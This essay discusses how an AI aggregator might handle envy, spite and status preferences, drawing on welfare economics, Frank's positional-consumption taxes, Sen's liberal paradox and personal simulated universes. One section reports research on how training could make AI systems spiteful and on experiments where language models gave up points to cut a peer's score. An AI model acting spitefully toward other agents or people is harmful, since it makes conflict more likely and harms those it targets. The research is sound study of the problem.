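Harsanyi's filter at first excluded only hostile preferences about others. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he excluded every external preference, including kind ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine. Nine people care about Ana's wellbeing a fifth as much as their own, and nobody else cares about Ben's. If kind preferences count, Ana's wellbeing has a weight of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and Ben's has a weight of 1. Ben would get the dose only if it helped him more than 2.8 times as much as it would help Ana. Dworkin's complaint about the swimmers applies with more force here, since Ben could die because other people don't care about him.

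Yet removing all external preferences would also remove wishes such as that the Amazon rainforest survive, at least for people who will never see it, or that nobody earn ten times what anyone else earns. These were the wants that people could share without conflict. If the aggregator counted happiness, as Ng proposed, it would still include a parent's grief or a conservationist's delight, but not a dying person's hope that the forest outlast them.

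Russell counts kind preferences and accepts that the result can look odd. If Bob cares half as much about Alice as about himself and she cares nothing for him, the robot maximizes 1.5·w_Alice + w_Bob, and Bob will usually end up with less. In the model, he doesn't mind. Russell asks readers who find this absurd to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. Harsanyi's original reason supports treating kindness and malice differently, since goodwill towards Bob can include helping him to help Alice, but it does little to justify giving less weight to people whom nobody loves.

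Whoever builds the filter must also decide which preferences are hostile. Harsanyi noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had wanted to count only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion. Sen and Williams discuss a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a woman not read it. The economist James Mirrlees would ignore the second wish, arguing that the man could simply decide not to be unhappy about her reading. That argument works better for this kind of meddling than for envy, which few people can decide to stop feeling.

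Limiting which outcomes are allowed avoids some of these difficulties. Russell told Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that a person's right to life overrides someone else's religious belief, however deeply held, that requires killing them. An AI can apply this rule without knowing whether the believer is malicious or sincere. Such rights would stop the robot from hurting Bob to please Alice, but not from giving his wellbeing half the weight of hers, so they can replace only part of the filter.

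Choosing who decides which preferences are envious or spiteful is no easier. If the AI's developers decide, their own moral views affect the result. If the public votes, a majority could classify a minority's complaints as envy and exclude them from the count.

### Spite that AI systems learn

An aggregator that filtered out all human malice could still do harm if it became malicious itself. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how this might happen. It uses "spite" to mean a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, which may be directed only at wrongdoers or a particular group. A spiteful AI would have less reason to avoid conflict, because its opponent's losses would partly make up for its own.

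Training could favour spite in several ways:

- Developers might select AIs by comparing them with each other. An AI that destroys a rival's points at a small cost to itself can finish ahead, as in the money-burning games, so developers who keep the top scorer will keep the attacker.
- A reputation for spite can make threats believable, so that other AIs give in.
- An AI that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
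- An AI may learn a reasonable habit, such as punishing cheats, and apply it too broadly. If the threat of a savage punishment always works during training, the AI never has to carry it out, and nothing teaches it to be milder.

Macé and colleagues suggest ways to make AIs less likely to learn spite. Developers could judge each AI by its own score, so that an attack would only lower that score and training would discourage attacking. They could reward AIs for benefiting others, replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove spiteful examples from human feedback. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there.

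The case for these measures is plausible but unproven. Macé and colleagues think they would matter most if developers otherwise failed to give an AI the goals they intended, but are unsure whether training could still shape its goals in that case. An AI with a reputation for mildness might also receive worse offers from ruthless rivals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is. They judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. On those odds, avoiding a needless contest between AIs in training seems to take little enough effort to be worth doing.

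Tests for spite are still crude. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight language models choose how to divide points between themselves and another model. In one set of options, a model could take 5 points while its peer got 7, or take 4 while its peer got 1. Any model that chose the second option gave up 1 point to reduce its peer's score by 6. Across the experiments, some models sacrificed points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others maximized their own points. Most denied being envious when asked directly, but several changed their choices once the researchers introduced competition.

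That test included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have since overtaken. The prompts also presented the game as an evaluation and included whether the model was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably have concluded that its task was to win, so the choices are weak evidence that any model wanted the other player to do badly.

*Outraged AI* (2025) tested punishment instead. Language models watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up as many as 9 of their own 10 points. It concluded that the models put emotion ahead of keeping points when enforcing fairness. But an AI that wanted to deter unfair divisions might give up just as many points as one that wanted revenge. Macé and colleagues regard telling these motives apart as an unsolved problem, and developers can't solve it by training AIs never to punish,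 because such AIs would be easy to exploit.

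## Taxing and limiting contests for rank

Even if an aggregator gives envy no weight, people may still waste a lot of time and money competing for rank. Economists have proposed taxes and rules to reduce this waste. These don't require anyone to decide which preferences are hostile, because they apply to what people buy and how long they work.

### Goods that growth can't supply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into two parts. In the *material* economy, better methods can keep increasing the supply of goods. The *positional* economy covers anything that is scarce by nature or social convention, or that gets worse as more people use it (definition from the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). Everyone might own a car, but not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard (both examples from Lee's *Fred Hirsch's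 Social Limits to Growth*, 2016).

Hirsch's category of positional goods is wider than positional preferences, because it includes houses that people would want even if they didn't care about status. He expected families to spend a growing share of their income on positional goods as they became richer, because their material wants would be easier to satisfy. In *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998) reply that this needn't happen, since people in much poorer societies have also spent heavily on status. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs burned blankets and canoes to show who could afford to lose more.

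Their model explains why the trend could go either way. Suppose that people buy ordinary goods, c, and status goods, s, and that a person's status is their own s divided by the average. If the two kinds of goods matter equally at the start and everyone behaves alike, people choose

s = c^(1 − γ),

where γ is a number below 1. It is higher if people readily accept ordinary goods in place of status. The table shows what happens when consumption of ordinary goods rises from 1 to 100.

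| γ | Status spending at first | Status spending later | Status share of spending at first | Status share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 9% |

As people get richer, they gain less from additional ordinary goods, which makes status more attractive. But their rivals are richer too, so outdoing them costs more. Hirsch's prediction holds only if the first effect is stronger.

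### Spending more without moving up

When spectators at a stadium stand up to see better, those behind them have to stand too, and nobody gets a better view. Robert Frank uses this comparison in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (2024). Job candidates buy expensive suits to look better than their rivals, but if they all do, their chances stay the same and they have less money. Parents take riskier jobs for higher pay so that they can afford a house near a good school. When many parents do this, house prices rise, and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half.

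Such an arms race requires people to care more about their relative position in some things than in others. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, gives the example of housing and holidays. People care more about how their house compares with other people's than about how their holidays compare, as the Costa Rican survey also found, so they work too much and spend too much on housing. If they cared equally about relative position in both, the appeal of having a bigger house than their neighbours would be offset by the pain of having less free time than them, and there would be no arms race.

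Frank also thinks that spending at the top spreads downwards. The rich build larger houses, which changes what the people just below them consider adequate, and so on down the income scale. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he compares two small cities, Danville, Indiana, and Mount Vernon, Illinois. The typical family in Danville earned about $10,000 a year less, but the typical house there cost $131,000, compared with $62,000 in Mount Vernon. Incomes were much more unequal in Danville, where families near the top earned 4.6 times the median, compared with 2.0 times in Mount Vernon.

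Across 181 school districts, the median house price was about $38,000 higher for each additional point in this ratio. Frank's analysis controlled for median income, the share of retired people and school spending, but not for other influences such as proximity to a large city. The link with inequality is therefore suggestive, and may partly reflect where rich people choose to live.

### A tax that restores the best common choice

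A simple model shows how a tax can stop such a race. Suppose each hour of work produces one unit of consumption. A person who works h hours a week and consumes c, while the average person consumes C, has the utility

U = ln(c − aC) − h/40.

The number a is the degree of positionality. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of consumption worth less than the one before, and the last term accounts for lost leisure. One more unit of consumption is worth 1/(c − aC), and the hour of leisure given up to earn it is worth 1/40.

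Ana is one person among many, so she ignores her own effect on the average. She keeps working until the two amounts are equal, which happens when c − aC = 40. Everyone else does the same, so c equals C and

c = 40 ÷ (1 − a).

If a is 0.3, everyone works 57.1 hours.

Now suppose that they choose a single working week for everyone. Average consumption then rises with their own, so they maximize ln((1 − a)c) − c/40. Another unit of consumption is now worth 1/c, and the best choice is c = 40. When they choose separately, each person works about 17 hours too many.

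A tax can close the gap. If the government takes a share t of earnings and divides the revenue equally, an extra hour brings Ana only 1 − t units. She stops when (1 − t)/(c − aC) = 1/40, which gives

c = 40(1 − t) ÷ (1 − a).

This equals 40 when t = a, so the right tax is 30 per cent.

| Tax rate | Hours and consumption | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.1 | 2.26 |
| 30% | 40.0 | 2.33 |
| 60% | 22.9 | 2.20 |

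With the 30 per cent tax, everyone consumes 30 per cent less and is better off by their own standards. Each extra unit a person consumes lowers other people's standing by the equivalent of 0.3 units, and the tax makes the consumer take this loss into account. Ljungqvist and Uhlig prove the result for a wider family of utility functions in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*. They also find that if people compare their consumption with what others consumed in the past, the tax should rise in booms and fall in recessions.

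### When people differ

*Conspicuous Leisure* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2009) shows that everyone should face the same tax rate, equal to the average degree, provided that people don't compete over leisure. If half the population has a degree of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, that rate is again 30 per cent. It doesn't depend on a person's own degree, because Ana's spending harms other people's standing by the same amount whether or not she cares about her own.

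If people compare their free time, someone who works longer makes everyone else's leisure look better, so the tax should be lower. With an average degree of 0.3 for consumption and 0.1 for leisure, and no link between wages and concern for leisure, the best tax rate is about 22 per cent for someone on the average wage. It is 26 per cent for someone on twice that wage and 14 per cent for someone on half, because a low earner gives up more leisure to buy the same goods. If both degrees are 0.3, the tax on the average earner falls to zero, as one would expect from Frank's account of the arms race.

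These rates are based on the assumption that the government knows how much each person could earn. In practice it sees only what they actually earn, and a high tax may lead capable people to earn less. The best rates then also depend on whether capable people care more about rank than low earners do.

The right tax also depends on why people compare themselves with others. *Optimal Taxation and Social Preferences* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2023) considers people who dislike being either behind or ahead. When Ana earns more, people poorer than her dislike falling further behind, but people richer than her like being less far ahead. If people compare themselves with each individual, the ideal tax is positive at the top of the income distribution and negative at the bottom. If they compare themselves only with the average, it can be zero for everyone. Surveys rarely distinguish these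 motives from a wish to come first, so a government can't work out the right tax from survey answers alone.

Everyone gained from the tax when they were all alike, but some people may lose when incomes differ. In the model of *Cardinal Sins?*, the rich can end up worse off, much like a factory that has to pay for its pollution. An aggregator that made only changes everyone accepted might therefore have to reject the tax, even if it raised total utility.

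### Taxing spending, capping hours and buying diamonds

Frank would replace the American income tax with a steeply progressive tax on consumption. Families would report their income and savings, as many already do, and subtract the savings and $10,000 per person from their income. A couple who earned $200,000 and saved $50,000 would pay tax on $130,000. The rate would start low and rise with spending. The top rates could be higher than those of the income tax because a consumption tax wouldn't discourage saving.

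Some critics doubt that a tax would change how billionaires live. Frank answers that many rich people in Manhattan could afford to buy the whole building they live in, but few have apartments larger than 10,000 square feet. He thinks most of them would own houses twice that size if they lived in Houston or Cleveland, where space costs less than half as much. He accepts that the tax would probably increase wealth inequality, since the rich can save more, so he would keep a strong inheritance tax.

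People can also agree to limit the contest directly. A 40-hour cap on the working week would have the same effect as the 30 per cent tax in the example, because everyone in it is alike. But if Ana urgently needs extra money, the cap stops her from earning it, while the tax lets her work longer if she pays it. Frank prefers taxes for this reason, and compares them to pollution charges, which let the firms that find it hardest to cut back pay to keep polluting.

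Rules may be better than taxes where the danger is serious. Frank interprets workplace safety laws as an agreement not to trade safety for an advantage in competing for housing. In 2001, he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated that US regulators, who then valued a saved life at about $4 million, should use between $4.7 million and $7 million to account for this competition.

Governments can tax a few goods with almost no loss to the buyer. *Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (Ng, 1987) calls these *diamond goods*, which people value for their cost. Suppose that Ben wants to give a ring worth $5,000 and that nobody minds how big the stone is. If a tax doubles the price of diamonds, he still spends $5,000, but he gets half as much diamond and the government collects $2,500. The ring serves his purpose just as well, and fewer people have to mine diamonds. *Bling Bling Taxation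 and the Fiscal Virtues of Hip Hop* (Engström, 2010) adds that a government should subsidize things that make people want diamond goods, such as hip hop. But people value few goods only for their cost. They also buy expensive cars for comfort, and lose some of it if a tax leads them to choose a worse car.

### Doubts about the remedy

A tax on one contest may only shift competition to another. *Against Makeup?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objects that Frank gives no evidence that the activities he wants to tax involve more wasteful status-seeking than those he wants to subsidize. A tax on all consumption would partly prevent competition from shifting, because nobody could avoid the tax by competing with clothes instead of cars. But it exempts saving, so it would not restrain people who compete over wealth. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) presents a model in which markets break up the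 worst contests and turn some of them into useful ones, whereas governments often sustain a single hierarchy.

Some contests benefit people outside them. Bates (2012), in a review of one of Frank's books, cites Adam Smith's view that striving for position drives technological progress, and argues for weighing these gains against the waste. A critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses one of Frank's own remarks to argue that the contest to hire a chief executive isn't mere waste if a slightly more talented one can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a company's yearly profit.

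If the model includes such benefits, so that every unit Ana produces also gives other people 0.1 units, the best tax falls from 30 to 23 per cent. It reaches zero when other people get about 0.43 units. A single tax rate will therefore be too high for inventors and too low for people whose work only makes their applications look better. Frank would spend some of the revenue on medical research, which could make up for some of the lost discoveries.

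The economist Donald Boudreaux objects that policy shouldn't cater to envy any more than to prejudice against foreigners. Frank replies that greed motivates bank robbers, but nobody concludes that the law should ignore robbery. He also denies that envy is the main problem, since parents who fall behind in the housing market lose a place for their children at a decent school. The second reply is better, because Frank conceded in his 2004 lecture that if hurt feelings were the only harm, it might be best to let people get used to them.

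Even a government that agreed with Boudreaux might choose the same tax. In *Paternalism against Veblen*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2014) compare a government that respects the desire for relative consumption with one that dismisses it. If everyone has the same degree of positionality and compares themselves with the average, both governments can reach their ideal outcome with the same tax formula. If that degree is 0.3, the first government taxes Ana because 30 per cent of her gain comes at other people's expense, and the second because it thinks that 30 per cent isn't worth having. Simulations in the version published in 2018 also gave similar tax levels in many cases where the formulas differed. An aggregator may therefore be able to set the tax without first deciding whether to filter out concern for rank.

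Setting the tax would still require knowing how strong the concern is. The Costa Rican students had an average degree of 0.40, but Bottan and colleagues' American estimate was about 0.16. Suppose a government sets the tax at 40 per cent and the true degree is 0.16. People who would have worked 47.6 hours without the tax now work 28.6, when the best choice is still 40. Their utility falls from 2.50 to 2.46, so the tax leaves them worse off. Many countries already tax an extra unit of earnings at well over 16 per cent, so they have no reason to raise the rate if the lower estimate is right.

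Rank stays as scarce as before, however well a government sets the tax. If every mansion shrinks by a third, the same family still has the biggest one. An aggregator can offer the people in the example a large gain, the 17 hours a week they get back, but it can't raise anyone's rank without lowering someone else's.

### Rank when machines do the work

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that status would stay scarce even if material goods became abundant. People would then have to compete for status, which machines couldn't copy.

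That could well be other people's time. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks began hiring more baristas after deciding it had automated too much.

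Human attention can be scarce without being positional, since two people who each want an hour of conversation can give it to each other. But across a whole society, people can't receive more hours of service than they provide. If a large staff becomes a sign of success, most people will have to go without one, however rich they are.

Imas's work also suggests that people value exclusivity itself. According to Velikov's summary of *What Will Be Scarce?*, people in one experiment were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group couldn't get it. Because the exclusion was random, owning the product didn't show that the buyer was rich or had good taste. In another experiment, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and of AI-made art by 21 per cent.

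Whether people would devote most of their new wealth to such things depends on γ in Brekke and colleagues' model, which nobody can yet measure at a hundred times today's income. Automation would also change which taxes work. If machines did all the work, a wage tax would correct nothing, because nobody would be working long hours to keep up with others. But people could still use up land, energy and computing power to outdo each other, and a consumption tax would cover those.

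### Assistants that compete for their users

AI could also make these contests more intense. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job, and each uses an AI assistant to research the employer, rewrite the application and rehearse the interview. They are in the same position as the applicants in Frank's example of the interview suits, except that they compete through computing instead of tailoring.

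Let the job be worth 100 to each of them, and let Ana's chance of getting it equal her share of the computing that the two assistants use. If she buys x units at a price of p each and Ben buys y, her expected gain is

100·x/(x + y) − px.

She buys more until another unit adds only as much to her expected winnings as it costs, which happens when 100·y/(x + y)² = p. Ben does the same, so x equals y, and each spends px = 25. Each still has a one-half chance of winning, but now expects to gain 25 rather than the 50 they would have expected if both had left their assistants switched off.

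The size of each bill doesn't depend on the price of computing. If the price halves, each assistant uses twice as much and the bill stays the same, so cheaper AI doesn't make the contest less wasteful. Computing used this way behaves like Ng's diamonds. A tax that doubled its price would leave both bills at 25, but half of the money would go to the government, which could return it.

The example exaggerates the waste if the assistants do something useful, such as helping the employer see which applicant suits the job better or steering Ben towards another job he would prefer. It understates the waste if the employer has to read a hundred polished applications instead of ten.

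Assistants might also make it easier to limit these contests. Frank thinks candidates can't enforce an agreement to buy cheaper suits, because each would gain by breaking it. Two assistants could perhaps agree on a limit and let each other check that they kept to it. If one company supplied both, it could impose the limit itself. But Ana would then have a reason to switch to a company whose assistant would try harder for her, so the limit would have to apply to every assistant her rivals could use.

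## Giving people separate spheres

Taxes and limits make competing for rank less expensive, but everyone still competes. Another approach is to divide the world so that each person decides what happens in their own part, and nobody has to combine conflicting wishes. Rights already do this for matters such as religion and dress. The hope that people can each excel at something different rests on the same idea, as does a proposal to give every person a simulated world. These divisions work well for wants that concern only a person's own part, but a wish to outrank somebody also concerns the other person's.

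### The liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that a society should let you choose the colour of your own walls, and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority would prefer something else. He then proved that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with unanimity. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, sets out three conditions. The first two, familiar from Arrow's theorem, are that the rule must work for any rankings and must follow any preference that everyone shares. The third, which is new, is that at least two people must each have a pair of outcomes that they alone decide between.

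No rule that meets all three can always find a best outcome. *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura 2007) retells Sen's example of a prude, a libertine and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
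| **Libertine** | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than risk its effect on the libertine. The libertine would enjoy it, but thinks it would do the prude more good. Suppose each man may decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude rules out reading it, because he prefers that nobody does. The libertine rules out leaving it unread, because he would rather read it. That leaves the libertine reading it, but both men would prefer that the prude read it, so every outcome loses to another.

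Preference filtering would break the circle by ignoring what each man wants the other to read. Julian Blau diagnosed both men as meddlers, who care more about the other man's protected choice than about their own. The prude ranks reading it himself one step below "nobody reads it", and the libertine reading it two steps below. With two people, the circle can't form unless both of them meddle, because their unanimous preferences have to connect one man's pair of options to the other's, and they can do so only if each man ranks the other's options further apart than his own. Blau avoids the circle by restricting the preferences that the rule has to handle, which excludes societies made up entirely of meddlers.

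Suzumura builds on another of Sen's answers, in which the prude still wishes that the libertine wouldn't read the book, but asks that this wish not count against the libertine's right to read it. Unanimity requires everyone's preference to count, so one tolerant person is enough to break the circle, and the libertine gets to read the book.

Gibbard (1974), in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, reached the opposite result by letting people give up their rights. If both men insist on theirs, the libertine reads the book, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude does better by waiving his right and reading it himself, and the libertine prefers this too.

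Suzumura finds this kind of solution hard to accept because of another of Gibbard's examples. Two men are choosing colours for their bedroom walls. One likes white for his own walls and the other likes yellow, whatever his neighbour has, but each cares even more that his neighbour's walls are the colour he himself likes. If both waive their rights, the man who likes white gets yellow walls and the man who likes yellow gets white ones. Gibbard could reply that people's rights are theirs to bargain away. That reply is good if the two men really made the bargain, but much weaker if an aggregator inferred it from their rankings and acted on it.

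The philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the paradox can still arise when people describe and understand the same events differently, according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would ease it.

### Walls that match

Sen's paradox depends on people having wishes about each other's private business. Gibbard found another conflict that arises even when each person's wishes are about their own business, such as the colour of their walls. Suppose Ana wants her walls to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to differ from hers. Each has the right to choose white or blue for their own walls, whatever colour the other has.

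| Ana's walls | Ben's walls | Who objects | What they would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Ben | His walls to blue |
| White | Blue | Ana | Her walls to blue |
| Blue | Blue | Ben | His walls to white |
| Blue | White | Ana | Her walls to white |

The fourth change brings them back to the first row. If an aggregator must respect every objection, it has to reject all four outcomes. The circle doesn't depend on unanimity, so one tolerant person can't break it by declining to press a nosy preference.

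The problem arises because neither Ana nor Ben has a favourite colour. Ana wants her walls to match Ben's, so he changes which colour she wants each time he repaints, and she does the same to him. If Ana liked white and Ben liked blue regardless of the other's walls, they could each paint once and stop. Dougherty and Edward (2022) prove in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* that rights alone can't produce a circle if people's preferences about their own affairs don't depend on other people's in this way. Under a stronger version of the condition, there is no circle even when the rule must also respect unanimity.

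Gibbard's waivers stop the repainting, but they can't please both neighbours. Suppose that Ana's order of preference is white–white, blue–blue, blue–white, white–blue, and Ben's is blue–white, white–blue, white–white, blue–blue, with Ana's walls named first in each pair. If they start at blue–white, Ana could repaint to reach white–white. Ben would then switch to blue, leaving her with white–blue, which she likes less than blue–white. Gibbard therefore treats her right as waived. Ben's right to move away from white–white is waived for the same reason. Ana can still reject white–blue, and Ben can still reject blue–blue. This leaves white–white, which is Ana's favourite, and blue–white, which is Ben's.

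A chapter in Suzumura's book, written with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, gives a different answer, using shirts instead of walls as its example. On this view, Ana has a right to paint her own walls, but that right does not extend to the combination of colours that results. Suppose she and Ben each have to paint without knowing what the other will do, and both want to avoid their worst outcome. Ana then chooses blue and Ben chooses white. Their walls don't match, and under Sen's definition this could count as a violation of Ana's right, because she prefers white–white. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura deny that anyone has violated it, since she chose her paint freely. Similarly, they say that a person with a right to be different may try to dress unlike everyone else without being punished, but cannot require others to cooperate.

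This is the better account of rights, and it shows that they can do little for a positional want. Ana's right to train for the race in the previous section doesn't entitle her to finish ahead of Ben, so respecting everyone's rights leaves their conflict unresolved. If newcomers want to dress like the elite and the elite want to look different from the newcomers, both groups can exercise their right to keep changing their clothes forever without either getting what it wants. If two neighbours each want the taller house, each will add a floor whenever the other does, until one of them runs out of money or the building code stops them.

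### A ladder for everyone

If people can't all rank first at one activity, perhaps they can rank first at different ones. Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can sink only one. He thinks he is very good at it until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along.

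Nozick doubted that a government could cure the resulting envy by making people equal in one respect, such as wealth. People would attach more importance to looks, intelligence or athletic skill instead, and the envy would return. He thought the most promising arrangement was a society with no shared view of which things matter most, so that each person has a good chance of finding something they do well and some others also value.

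A small example shows why this can work. Ana, Ben and Carla each run, play chess and sing. Coming first among the three in an activity is worth 3 points, second is worth 2 and third is worth 1.

| | Running | Chess | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Carla** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If all three people weight the activities equally, each has an average score of 2. Now suppose that each gives a weight of 80 per cent to their own best activity and 10 per cent to each of the others. Ana's view of herself is now

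0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.7.

Ben and Carla also give themselves 2.7, and each of the three thinks they are ahead of the other two. Their scores always added up to 6 when everyone used the same scale, but separate scales have raised the total to 8.1.

Separate spheres improve people's opinions of themselves but worsen their opinions of each other. Ben, who cares mostly about chess, gives Ana 2.0, and Carla, who cares mostly about singing, gives her 1.3. Ana's average score from the other two therefore falls from 2 to 1.65, and Ben's and Carla's averages fall by the same amount. Each judge has 6 points to share among the three of them, and can give one person more only by giving another less. Separate spheres can help people who want to think well of themselves, but in this example they would disappoint anyone who mainly wants to impress everyone else. Ana might do better by spending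 her time with other runners, who also judge people mostly by their running, but some of them would probably be faster than she is.

Whether dividing people into smaller groups helps also depends on what they want from rank. Splitting one ranking of 100 people into ten rankings of ten raises the number of first places from one to ten, which helps people who want to come first in something. On average, it makes no difference to people who care about the share of their rivals they beat, and it is worse for people who want as many others as possible below them.

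### Ladders have ranks too

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this remedy in response to Phil Goetz's 2010 post about the two AIs. One doubted that people can choose which hierarchies to care about, and asked why, if we could stop caring about one part of our standing, we couldn't stop caring about all of it. On this view, a champion at the online game World of Warcraft is making the best of limited options and would instantly change places with the hundredth-best tennis player in the world.

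The objection is that people also rank the activities. If Ana, Ben and Carla all agree that running deserves 80 per cent of the weight, Ana scores 2.7, Carla 2.0 and Ben 1.3. The total is still 6, and Ben comes last despite being the best chess player. Adding more minor activities doesn't change this as long as everyone agrees they are minor.

The evidence in that discussion was anecdotal. The commenter recalled that at school, dominating German competitions and classes in maths or science only drew their attention to the orchestra and to the maths and debating contests that they couldn't dominate. Another commenter knew someone who ran an unofficial server for a popular online game, and this position apparently made him very attractive to players he met in person. So high status in an obscure group can bring real rewards, at least from others in that group.

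Anthony de Jasay makes the pessimistic case in Econlib's *Envy*, a chapter written partly in answer to Nozick, who saw the variety of inequalities as a source of consolation. De Jasay agrees that there will always be countless inequalities to choose from, since no government can redistribute poise or sex appeal. But he expects people who like to compare themselves with others to notice the inequalities in which they lose, and to soon find another if one is removed.

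Studies of income give some support both to the idea that separate spheres help and to doubts about it. University of California employees who learned that their colleagues earned more became less satisfied, which suggests that people can't easily switch to a more flattering comparison. Football fans, too, keep following losing teams when they could pick a winning one. But income rank was less closely linked to life evaluation in less materialistic countries, as we would expect if low income rank hurts less where people also value other things.

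People's surroundings may matter more than their choices. Nozick observed that students are proudest of getting into a prestigious college during their last two months of high school. Once they arrive, everyone around them has got in too, so they start comparing themselves on something else. This suggests that an AI could help some people by introducing them to activities and companions that suit them, without changing what they value.

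An AI would probably do worse if it tried to organise the whole scheme. Nozick warned that a popular central campaign to make people care less about one kind of distinction would turn contributing to the campaign into the new distinction. An AI that awarded everyone a title in some tiny category would have a similar problem, because people would know that everyone had one. Highly capable AI could also outclass people in every activity, as Jerry West outclassed the best basketball player in Nozick's village. People might still care about being the best human, as they do in chess decades after computers overtook them.

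Nozick's account also leaves out people who can value what they do without ranking themselves against others. He conceded in a footnote that it would be strange to want to be the holiest person alive rather than as holy as possible. Such cases seem fairly common, though he treated them as rare exceptions. A cook can tell whether a soup is good without knowing how many people make a better one. People who take satisfaction in their work for reasons like this create no conflict for an aggregator to resolve.

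### A universe for each person

The most complete division would give every person a world of their own. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy splits the task of aligning AI with many people into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part and proposes to skip the second, which may be impossible. A superintelligent AI would run a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection, a personal version of CEV.

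People could enter a simulation as software copies of their minds, or stay in their bodies while robots looked after them. They could have adventures there, study mathematics or undo decisions they regretted. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the world wouldn't have to be fair, because its other inhabitants would be like characters in a video game. Yampolskiy cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such simulations.

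Separate spheres would resolve many wishes that conflict on one planet, and the AI wouldn't need to compare their strength or hold a vote. Charles and Francis could each rule a simulated Milan. Everyone could have a house by the sea, since the AI could simulate as much coastline as they liked. People who want to be richer than their neighbours only to outbid them for such houses would then lose interest in being richer.

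Some disputes would remain about the physical world, which Yampolskiy calls base reality. A person who wants the actual Amazon rainforest to survive would not be satisfied by a simulated one. Someone would also have to decide how much computing power each universe receives. Yampolskiy leaves this to a superintelligence that allocates resources without conflict, but that would be difficult if people care how their share compares with others'. A person who wants the largest universe is in the same position as the collector who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival.

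### Beating someone who isn't there

Suppose that Ana and Ben each want to outrank the other. Each moves into a separate universe, where they defeat a perfect imitation of the other at everything.

| | What Ana believes | What Ben believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They know about the simulation** | She has beaten an imitation | He has beaten an imitation | Neither has beaten the other |
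| **They have forgotten it** | She has beaten Ben | He has beaten Ana | Neither has beaten the other |

The first row would satisfy people who enjoy the experience of winning, as many video game players do, but not someone who wants to be ahead of the real Ben. The second row is closer to Yampolskiy's plan. He thinks it would probably be desirable to make users forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't feel that nothing is real. Ana and Ben would then both falsely believe that they had won, though at least one of those beliefs would have to be false in any world.

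Asking people beforehand would reveal which of them care whether they are really ahead. If Ana wants only the feeling of victory, she can accept the offer and forget having done so. If she wants to actually be ahead of Ben, she has good reason to refuse, because she knows she would later be mistaken about it. An AI that moved her into a separate sphere without asking would be treating her as if she wanted only the feeling.

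Yampolskiy calls personal universes strictly better for everyone except people who value making other people's universes worse. That exception covers spiteful people and many who are merely competitive. If each person's life is scored in points, Ana might value her own score minus *a* times Ben's. When the AI raises both scores from 10 to 100, she gains 90 if *a* is 0 and 54 if it is 0.4. If *a* is 1, she cares only about her lead over Ben, so she gains nothing when both scores rise by the same amount. Yampolskiy worries that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, and in this last case Ana has a motive to do so.

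The same difficulty arises when people want their group to win. The AI could show the supporters of each team in a football cup final a match that their own side wins, and every fan would be delighted. But most would probably object if they learned that the match had never taken place.

### The feeling of status without the fact

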